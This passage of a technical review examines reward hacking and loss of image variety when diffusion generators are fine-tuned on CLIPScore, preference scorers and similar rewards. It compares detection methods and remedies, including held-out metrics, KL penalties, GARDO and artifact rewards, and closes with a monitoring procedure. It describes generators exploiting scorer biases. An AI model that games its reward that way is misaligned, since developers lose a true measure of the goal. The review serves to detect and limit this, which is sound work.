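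The inception score is usually calculated with a classifier called Inception v3. Hu and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's image encoder because Inception v3 was trained on ImageNet, which is much narrower than Stable Diffusion's training data. But CLIP's encoder outputs a vector rather than label probabilities, and they do not explain how they converted one into the other. The CLIPScore reward also comes from a CLIP model, so training on it moves the pictures' CLIP vectors, which could change the inception score even if the pictures were as varied as before.

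The score may also miss repetition that users notice. If the calculation pools all the animal prompts, differences between species keep the score high even when every bear looks the same. Style is not measured separately, so the claim that B²-DiffuRL largely keeps the original style rests on sample pictures.

The differences are also small. DDPO lowered the score on the animal prompts by 0.0293, or 2.2%. Hu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds but give no spread for these figures. They also combined their method, B²-DiffuRL, with three other training algorithms on the animal prompts. In all seven comparisons, the ordinary method lowered the score and B²-DiffuRL lowered it less, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

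### Unseen prompts and human raters

A method could preserve variety simply by training less effectively. B²-DiffuRL reached higher CLIPScores than DDPO, however, including on 1,600 pictures for prompts that it had not used in training. The next table gives these scores together with the choices of the 80 raters:

| | Animals and activities | Coloured fruit and vegetables | Positions of objects |
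|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, original model | 0.3515 | 0.3168 | 0.2977 |
| CLIPScore, DDPO | 0.3698 | 0.3175 | 0.3134 |
| CLIPScore, B²-DiffuRL | 0.3748 | 0.3252 | 0.3183 |
| Raters' choice, original model | 4.67% | 12.95% | 10.54% |
| Raters' choice, DDPO | 5.08% | 18.41% | 10.89% |
| Raters' choice, B²-DiffuRL | 90.25% | 68.64% | 78.57% |

The unseen animal prompts only recombined familiar parts. For example, training included "a dolphin riding a bike" and the test included "a dolphin playing chess". The fruit prompts used rarer colours, such as "white lemon", and DDPO gained almost nothing over the original model on these.

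The raters clearly preferred B²-DiffuRL, but their choices did not match the differences in CLIPScore. On the animal prompts, DDPO scored 0.018 higher than the original model, and B²-DiffuRL scored only 0.005 higher than DDPO. Yet raters chose DDPO's pictures about as rarely as the original model's, and B²-DiffuRL's about 18 times as often. They may have noticed improvements in prompt match that barely affect CLIPScore, or the cartoon style and empty backgrounds may have influenced them even though the question was about the prompt.

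The study cannot show that DDPO failed to improve prompt match. Raters named only the best of three pictures, so a picture that always came second would have received no votes. Hu and colleagues also do not report how they selected the pictures or how many each rater saw. The result would have been much easier to interpret if raters had compared two pictures at a time and judged match, style and variety separately.

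### Loss of variety on newer generators

More recent studies measure variety among pictures generated from the same prompt. Kang and colleagues distinguish *semantic collapse*, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from *diversity collapse*, in which the pictures become alike. They measure diversity collapse by averaging the distances between pairs of pictures under LPIPS and DreamSim, two measures of visual similarity.

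In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) measured variety by generating five images for each of 400 prompts and averaging the cosine distances between their embeddings from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. Variety fell steadily as they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 by back-propagating through the reward. The model began to produce similar faces and put the same spots of light in the background.

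They then ran the early denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the fine-tuned one. Out of 40 steps, the original model took the first ten for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the first 20 for the larger SDXL:

| Generator and reward | Distance, fine-tuned model for all steps | Distance, original model for early steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.172 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.179 | 0.219 |
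| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.153 | 0.232 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 | 0.217 |

This is consistent with much of the variety disappearing in the early steps. The evidence would be stronger if Sorokin and colleagues had also tried using the original model for only the late steps, since using it for any of the steps might restore some variety. They also do not report final distances for the original model alone, so the table does not show how much of the lost variety they recovered.

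More variety did not always mean a worse match with the prompt. For SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, the combined procedure lowered the HPSv2.1 score from 39.31 to 37.02 but raised CLIPScore, which was not the reward, from 31.96 to 33.69 (multiplied by 100). PickScore also rose, from 22.96 to 23.25, while two other preference scores fell slightly, ImageReward from 1.475 to 1.445 and MPS from 16.36 to 16.32. Hu and colleagues call the trade-off between prompt match and variety inherent, but these scores are too mixed to show whether it occurred here.

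Sorokin and colleagues' full method, ImageReFL, also concentrates training on the late steps. It adds noise to real photographs, trains the generator to complete them in a way that raises the reward, and mixes in some ordinary training. In a study with 4,800 votes, people judged its pictures more varied than those from ordinary reward training in between 68.5% and 77.25% of comparisons.

Newer reinforcement-learning methods have the same problem. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes nearly identical characters and viewpoints after training with methods such as Flow-GRPO. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SD3.5-M produced repetitive subjects and compositions after training on PickScore. The region that the pictures occupied in DreamSim's vector space shrank throughout training. Their method adds a bonus for pictures that differ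 from others in the same group, among other changes. At the same level of alignment, it produced between 3.88% and 81.42% more variety than existing methods, so the benefit evidently depends on the setting.

None of these studies used CLIPScore alone or the BERTScore reward. Their results make it likely that current generators would also lose variety, but don't show whether images of a bear washing dishes would still become cartoon-like.

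### When the drift is reward hacking

Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. Chen and colleagues call it *preference mode collapse*, classify it as a form of reward hacking and blame the biases of the scorer. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) similarly says that generators converge on the styles, compositions and colours that reward models score highly. Liu and colleagues argue that a better scorer would not be enough, because maximising any reward narrows the output. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible generator is

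$$\pi^*(x_0 \mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, e^{r(x_0, c)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator. Suppose that a photograph and a drawing were equally likely at first and now score 0.360 and 0.362. At $\beta = 0.01$, the drawing becomes 1.2 times as likely as the photograph, and at $\beta = 0.001$, 7.4 times. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring picture remains, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

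The formula gives the result of unlimited training, so it does not predict how much variety is lost in a run of 25,600 queries. Pictures with exactly equal scores also keep their original frequencies relative to one another. The two accounts are compatible, since the scorer's biases can determine which pictures training favours, and maximising the score determines how far those pictures displace the rest.

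Whether a loss of variety counts as reward hacking depends on the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of average rewards. If the true reward is calculated for each picture separately, a generator that always draws the same excellent bear does as well as one that draws many different excellent bears. The loss of variety is a failure only if the goal applies to the whole set, as it does when a user asks for four pictures to choose from.

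The published experiments do not show why training produced a cartoon style. The scorer may rate drawings higher than equally correct photographs, in which case training exploited a bias in the scorer. Alternatively, the style could be a side effect of learning the task, if drawings were correct more often than photographs.

When a prompt names a style, evaluators do not have to guess what the user wants. Chen and colleagues' test, DivGenBench, contains 3,200 prompts that request particular identities, artistic styles, layouts or tones, and measures whether the generator still produces the requested range. A fine-tuned model that draws a cartoon for "a photograph of a bear washing dishes" has failed the prompt. If such failures became more common during training while the model's reward rose, that is reward hacking by any of these definitions.

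## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

The training reward rises both when a generator gets better at its task and when it exploits the scorer, so a developer cannot tell the two apart from the reward curve alone. They also have to measure something that training did not maximise, such as human judgements, a held-out metric or the variety of the images.

### Why a held-out metric must fail differently

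Any score combines the quality it is meant to measure with some error. Suppose training changes the true quality of the pictures by $\Delta q$ and the reward's error by $\Delta e$. The reward $r$ and the held-out metric $h$ then change by

$$\Delta r = \Delta q + \Delta e, \qquad \Delta h = \Delta q + k\,\Delta e$$

where $k$ is the share of the reward's error that the held-out metric has in common with it. If quality falls by 0.02 while the error grows by 0.05, the reward rises by 0.03. A held-out metric with $k = 0$ falls by 0.02 and exposes the problem. With $k = 0.6$ it rises by 0.01 and appears to confirm an improvement.

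Nobody knows $k$ exactly, but the networks behind a score give a good hint. The table follows the descriptions by Hong and colleagues and, for HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, by Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*:

| Score | What it is built on |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | A small network on top of CLIP's image vector |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned on human preferences |
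| ImageReward | BLIP, with attention between image and text |
| HPSv3, UnifiedReward | The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| VQAScore | The probability that a vision-language model gives a particular answer |

(Kao and colleagues list ImageReward among the CLIP-based scores, but BLIP is a separate model.)

The scores in the first two rows are poor checks on a generator trained on CLIPScore, because in the GLIDE comparison the inflated score carried over from one CLIP model to another. These scores are also doubtful checks on a generator trained on BERTScore, because LLaVA receives its images through a CLIP encoder. The scores in the other rows are safer, but they may not be independent, since meaningless images can fool BLIP too.

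*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* also makes the point that held-out scorers help only if the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. Only one of its two checks on HPSv2 follows this principle, because the other was PickScore, which is also a fine-tuned CLIP.

### CLIPScore as a check on other rewards

Several recent papers use CLIPScore to check generators trained on other rewards. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73, variety fell from 21.84 to 15.6, and the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. CLIPScore (multiplied by 100), which was not part of the reward, rose from 28.2 to 28.4.

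The small rise in CLIPScore may reflect a real improvement in prompt match, since training on GenEval teaches a generator to draw the right objects. But a developer who watched only CLIPScore would have noticed nothing wrong. PickScore fell from 22.40 to 21.92 in the same run, so fine-tuning CLIP on human preferences evidently makes it more sensitive to picture quality.

Once a model is trained to maximise CLIPScore, the score no longer provides even a limited check on prompt match. The developer then needs another measure of prompt match and a separate measure of image quality.

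Quality scorers can also miss defects. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of sound and defective pictures, the LAION aesthetic predictor scored the defective picture higher in 118, which is worse than guessing. ImageReward did better, with 133 pairs right, 62 wrong and 7 tied. A steady aesthetic score, as for most prompts in the "four wolves" experiment, is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are free of defects.

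### Human judgement and variety

Human judgement is the closest measure of the true goal, and a modest number of comparisons can be enough. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used a design that would suit detecting reward hacking better than the best-of-three vote in the 80-rater study. Raters saw two anonymous sets of four pictures, made from the same random seeds by two differently trained models. They chose the set that matched the prompt better and, separately, the set with better image quality. Eight people judged 160 pictures from each model.

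A check for reward hacking should compare pictures from the current model with pictures from the original model or an earlier checkpoint. It also needs enough pictures. If people accept 50% of the pictures from one checkpoint and 40% from the next, the difference is about twice its standard error with 200 pictures from each. With 50 from each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Loss of variety needs its own measurement. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that ImageReward and PickScore judge each picture in isolation, so they cannot detect a generator that makes nearly the same picture from every seed. CLIPScore and the BERTScore reward have the same limitation. Passaro and colleagues generate 64 pictures per prompt and calculate

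$$\text{Div} = 1 - \lVert \mathbb{E}[z(x)] \rVert^2$$

where $z(x)$ is a picture's DreamSim vector, scaled to length 1. If all the pictures are identical, the average vector also has length 1 and the variety is 0. If half of them share one vector and the other half share another at a right angle to it, the variety is 0.5.

DreamSim has one branch based on DINO and one based on OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is a family of CLIP models, so the DINO branch is the safer choice after training on CLIPScore.

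### Early stopping

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to save checkpoints of the generator at regular intervals and keep the one with the best held-out results, which only requires generating images for evaluation. It is also one of the few remedies supported by evidence from CLIPScore. In the run by Ba and colleagues, the best checkpoint avoided most of the later damage. There seems to be no comparable test for the BERTScore reward.

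Fixing a stopping point in advance is risky because one that suits one reward may come far too late for another. Hong and colleagues planned about 3,000 steps for each reward but plot only the first 1,200 of the HPS run because its measurements began to collapse shortly afterwards. The runs on their other rewards showed no such collapse.

Early stopping can't separate improvements from damage when they occur together. If cartoons become more common while the model is learning to draw the bears holding their plates, every checkpoint will have some mixture of the two.

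### The KL penalty

A KL penalty acts throughout training by charging the generator for moving away from the original model. Fan and colleagues train the generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ -\alpha\, r(x_0, c) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl( p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \bigr) \right]$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the reward and the penalty. The sum over the denoising steps is an upper limit on the difference between the two models' distributions of finished pictures. When both models add the same amount of noise, each term reduces to

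$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

so the penalty is the squared gap between the two networks' estimates. The program has to run the original network as well as the new one at every step it trains.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some pictures had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the generator achieved a high reward and a high aesthetic score. The test used only one prompt and 50 pictures per model, and the reward was neither CLIPScore nor BERTScore. A larger run with the penalty, on 104 MS-COCO prompts, raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged (5.39 and 5.43). This run was compared with the original model, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

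The penalty also discourages good pictures if the original model rarely made them. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Accuracy, one to nine objects | Accuracy, ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 never succeeded on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", so a strong penalty would likewise pull the generator back towards pictures that fail.

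A more basic objection is that a KL penalty may amount to early stopping, because it slows training and a developer could get the same result by ending an unpenalised run sooner. The usual source for this claim is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study of overoptimisation in language models.

This can be checked for image generators because Passaro and colleagues evaluated every run at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward. If the penalty only delayed training, runs stopped at the same reward should look much the same whatever the value of $\beta$. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, using RAM, a fast method related to reward-weighted regression, and compared the runs at a reward of 0.96. They measured how far each run's pictures were from the original model's using the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of image features. Raising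 $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowered this distance from 219 to 137 and raised variety from 0.128 to 0.192, compared with 0.258 for the original model. Training took about twice as long.

In that experiment, the penalty therefore did more than stop training early. The effect was weaker on GenEval, where raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 increased variety from 0.170 to 0.184, and at $\beta = 4$ the generator did not reach the target of 0.95. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for CLIPScore or the BERTScore reward.

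### A penalty only where scorers disagree

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, tries to avoid the cost of penalising good pictures. It applies the KL penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious, which in practice is about a tenth of them. A picture is suspicious if it ranks much higher under the reward than under other scorers:

$$U(x) = w\bigl(\tilde R(x)\bigr) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{n=1}^{K} w\bigl(\hat R_n(x)\bigr)$$

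Here $w$ is the share of pictures in the batch that $x$ outscores, $\tilde R$ is the training reward, and the $\hat R_n$ are $K$ other scorers. He et al. used two, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If a picture beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its $U$ is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, and it is a likely candidate for the penalty.

GARDO has two further parts. It replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of updates, so that the penalty doesn't bring training to a halt. It also multiplies the positive normalised reward of each picture by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with a version of DINO, which favours good pictures that differ from the rest. With GenEval as the reward, the results after 2,000 steps were:

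| Training | GenEval (reward) | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept the full reward gain and avoided most of the damage. Its pictures still scored slightly worse than the original model's on HPSv3, while those produced with the ordinary penalty scored better than the original's. GARDO offers a better compromise between reward and image quality, but it does not eliminate hacking. ImageReward is also not a held-out metric in the GARDO rows, because GARDO uses it to help decide which pictures to penalise.

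The main experiments used GenEval and legible text as rewards. With CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor would be a poor check on the reward, because an image with a misleading CLIP vector could rank high on both and escape the penalty. A scorer built on a different vision-language model should work better. With BERTScore, some images would look suspicious only because the captioner happened to repeat the prompt's wording. Penalising these images would do little harm, but less of the penalty would then fall on images that exploit the scorer.

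He and colleagues also tried a simpler way to limit the noise that normalisation amplifies. They subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. The benefit was small. In the GenEval run without a penalty, the final HPSv3 score was 6.91 instead of 6.73.

### A reward for the absence of defects

Hong and colleagues took a different route and added a reward for the fault that they saw in every run, malformed objects. Their ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

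$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Only the wording of the question is improved, while the model stays unchanged. A program starts with a one-line question and collects pictures that the model judges wrongly. A language model then explains the errors and rewrites the question, and the program keeps the versions that work best. About 200 labelled examples were enough. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

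ArtifactReward preferred the intact picture in 161 of the 202 pairs and the defective one in 39, which was better than any existing scorer that Hong and colleagues tried. If these pairs overlap with the training examples, as the similar number of each suggests, the result somewhat overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy.

The training results are more persuasive because a different model, GPT-4o, graded the pictures. The prompts required some general knowledge, such as which food belongs to the Mid-Autumn Festival. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, the grades were:

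| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| HPS + object detector | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
| HPS + object detector + ArtifactReward | 0.4775 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt than before training. This is reward hacking by the stricter definition, if we treat GPT-4o's grades as the measure of the true goal. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its level before training and somewhat reduced aesthetic quality, but it hardly affected prompt match in these runs. None of the runs used a diffusion model, CLIPScore or the BERTScore reward.

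ArtifactReward is not given the prompt, so it cannot penalise a well-drawn dolphin beside a parked bike when the prompt asked for a dolphin riding one. Because it is instructed to ignore deliberate styles, it would probably not prevent a drift towards cartoons either. It adds one pass through a vision-language model per picture, which is a large increase in compute over CLIPScore alone but a smaller one for a reward that already needs a captioner.

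### Training against a flattened reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, which linked sharp peaks in the reward to hacking, rewards a picture for the score it keeps after a small change for the worse:

$$\max_\theta\; r\bigl( x_0(\theta + \epsilon) + \delta,\; c \bigr), \qquad \delta = -\rho\, \frac{\nabla_{x_0} r}{\lVert \nabla_{x_0} r \rVert}$$

The shift $\delta$ moves the picture a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and $\epsilon$ shifts the generator's weights in the same way. The reward should stay high if the picture actually shows a bicycle, but drop if it depended on a fragile pattern.

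The experiments trained several generators on HPSv2 by back-propagation. One run, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a method called AlignProp, shows the intended effect:

| | HPSv2.1 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised the reward but lowered PickScore, while training with the flattened reward raised all three scores. It also raised the reward far more than ordinary training did, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation in general. The differences were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3. In a human study, 17 raters chose the flattened version between 57% and 68% of the time, though the researchers consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

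The method should carry over to CLIPScore, which has a usable gradient, but this is untested. Each training step takes more compute because the program must generate the picture again with the shifted weights. For the BERTScore reward, which has no usable gradient, a developer could score several slightly noisy copies of a picture and keep the lowest result. However, random noise is far less likely than a chosen shift to move a picture off a peak in the reward, and each copy needs its own caption.

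### Keeping the whole set of pictures close to the original

The KL penalty compares denoising steps. Passaro and colleagues add a term that compares the pictures themselves, as a set. In their simplest version, each picture's reward changes by a multiple of

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert^b - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\, \lVert x - y \rVert^b$$

where $p$ is the current generator, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one, and $b$ is a number between 0 and 2. The average distance to other new pictures counts as a bonus and the average distance to the original model's pictures as a charge.

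Suppose all photographs of the dishwashing bear lie at position 0 and all drawings at position 10. The original model made equal numbers of each, but a new group contains one photograph and three drawings. With $b = 1$, the photograph gains 5 because it is 10 away from each of the other new pictures and, on average, 5 away from the original ones. Each drawing loses 1.7 because it is on average 3.3 away from the other new pictures and 5 away from the original ones. The term therefore encourages training to bring the photographs back, without needing style labels.

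Other versions use a Fréchet distance or variety measured with DreamSim. Passaro and colleagues added these terms to the ordinary penalty. At a GenEval score of 0.96, variety had fallen from the original model's 0.302 to 0.174 with the ordinary penalty alone, and to between 0.193 and 0.225 with the three versions. The best version therefore prevented about 40% of the loss. The added terms increased the time per training step by only 3% to 9%.

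The main experiments also used GenEval and legible text. The mechanism does not depend on the reward, and it looks like the most suitable of these remedies for the cartoon drift seen with CLIPScore and the BERTScore reward. However, it limits good changes as well as bad ones, so it also preserves the original model's biases and its failure to draw a dolphin on a bike.

### Replacing or combining the rewards

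A better scorer might be harder to exploit. VQAScore measures how likely a vision-language model is to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. Hong and colleagues tracked it during training and found no consistent rise under any reward, even as the rewards themselves went up. This makes VQAScore a useful held-out metric, but they did not train on it, so their results are little evidence of how well it would resist exploitation if used as a reward.

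The researchers also trained on a related reward, ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The run followed the same pattern as those on the other rewards. In this case, scores for aesthetic quality and human preference fell, and the generator produced simpler scenes centred on the named objects. ORM gave the sound and the defective picture the same score in 149 of the 202 pairs, so it did very little to discourage defects. GPT-4o nevertheless graded the ORM-trained models above the originals on prompt match, realism and aesthetic quality, so whether this counts as hacking depends on the baseline.

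Rubric-based rewards divide the judgement into explicit criteria. Kao and colleagues' system, AutoRubric-T2I, has a language model propose criteria from 256 pairs of pictures that people had ranked. A vision-language model then answers each criterion with a probability of "yes", and the reward is the weighted sum

$$s(x, c) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, P(\text{yes} \mid r_j, x, c)$$

where $r_j$ is a criterion. A regression chooses the weights that best reproduce the human rankings and drops redundant criteria. It keeps only positive weights, because with a negative one the generator would earn more by violating the criterion.

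On MMRB2, a recent set of human comparisons, CLIPScore agreed with people 52.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. HPSv3 reached 59.4%, and the rubrics reached 62.5% with an eight-billion-parameter model as judge. These comparisons cover overall preference as well as prompt match, so they partly reflect qualities that CLIPScore does not measure.

Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The original model scored 61.0 on UniGenBench++, which tests how well pictures follow short prompts. Training on HPSv3 lowered the score to 58.8, while training on the rubrics raised it to 62.7. In one case, the HPSv3-trained model added a person to a scene that should have contained only a chef's hat behind a snowball, and HPSv3 still scored the picture highly. Thirty people chose among four models on 20 prompts and picked the rubric-trained one 44.8% of the time, compared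 with 25% expected by chance. The rubrics also make hacking easier to find, since a developer can see which criteria a picture fails, but they require a separate question to the judge for every criterion.

Combining rewards is the most common approach, but it gives only partial protection. A weighted sum lets a large gain on one score outweigh a loss on another. If a picture gains two standard deviations on CLIPScore and loses one on a preference score, an equally weighted sum still rises. Hong and colleagues found that HPS plus an object detector trained more steadily than either alone, but the pictures remained oversaturated and still contained defects. When they added ArtifactReward to T2I-R1, a published combination that already used four scorers, GPT-4o's realism grade rose from 0.5925 to 0.6450.

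Adding a second reward can also slow training. When He et al. gave the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward a tenth of the weight each, the generator learned to write legible text much more slowly than with GARDO.

The most direct evidence on adding CLIPScore to a preference reward comes from Wang and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev run, in which adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised the overall GenEval score but did little to improve object positioning. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so the two probably share many errors. Combining CLIPScore with a scorer from another family, such as HPSv3 or ArtifactReward, would be more promising, though there seem to be no published tests of either combination.

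### A procedure for a training run

No one has tested a complete set of safeguards on either reward, so the following procedure is reasonable but unproven. Its numbers suit a budget of 25,000 to 50,000 queries.

1. Before training, choose 40 prompts, half of them absent from the training set, and generate eight pictures for each with fixed random seeds. Score these 320 pictures with every metric below to provide a baseline.
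2. Repeat this every ten batches of 256 pictures and save the generator each time. Record the reward, a measure of prompt match that does not rely on CLIP (VQAScore with a different encoder, or separate questions about objects, counts and relations), a measure of defects, and DINO variety among the eight pictures for each prompt.
3. Count drawings and plain backgrounds separately, along with pictures that contain lettering. For CLIPScore, also score a copy with the lettering painted over. For the BERTScore reward, save every caption.
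4. At each checkpoint, look at about 20 random pictures, the 20 with the highest reward, and the 20 whose rank under the reward most exceeds their rank under the held-out metrics. With the BERTScore reward, read the captions beside them. Inspect at once if the reward suddenly rises faster, since a newly discovered shortcut can have that effect.
5. Stop when the reward is still rising but prompt match, defects or variety has worsened at two checkpoints in a row. With 320 pictures and a pass rate near 50%, a difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a single fall of three points means little.
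6. Return to the best earlier checkpoint. If the run stopped before the pictures were good enough, restart from there with a small KL penalty, and add a term for variety if repetition was the problem.
7. Have people compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model on new prompts, judging prompt match and quality separately and looking at several pictures per prompt. The held-out metrics helped to select this checkpoint, so they are no longer fully independent evidence for it.
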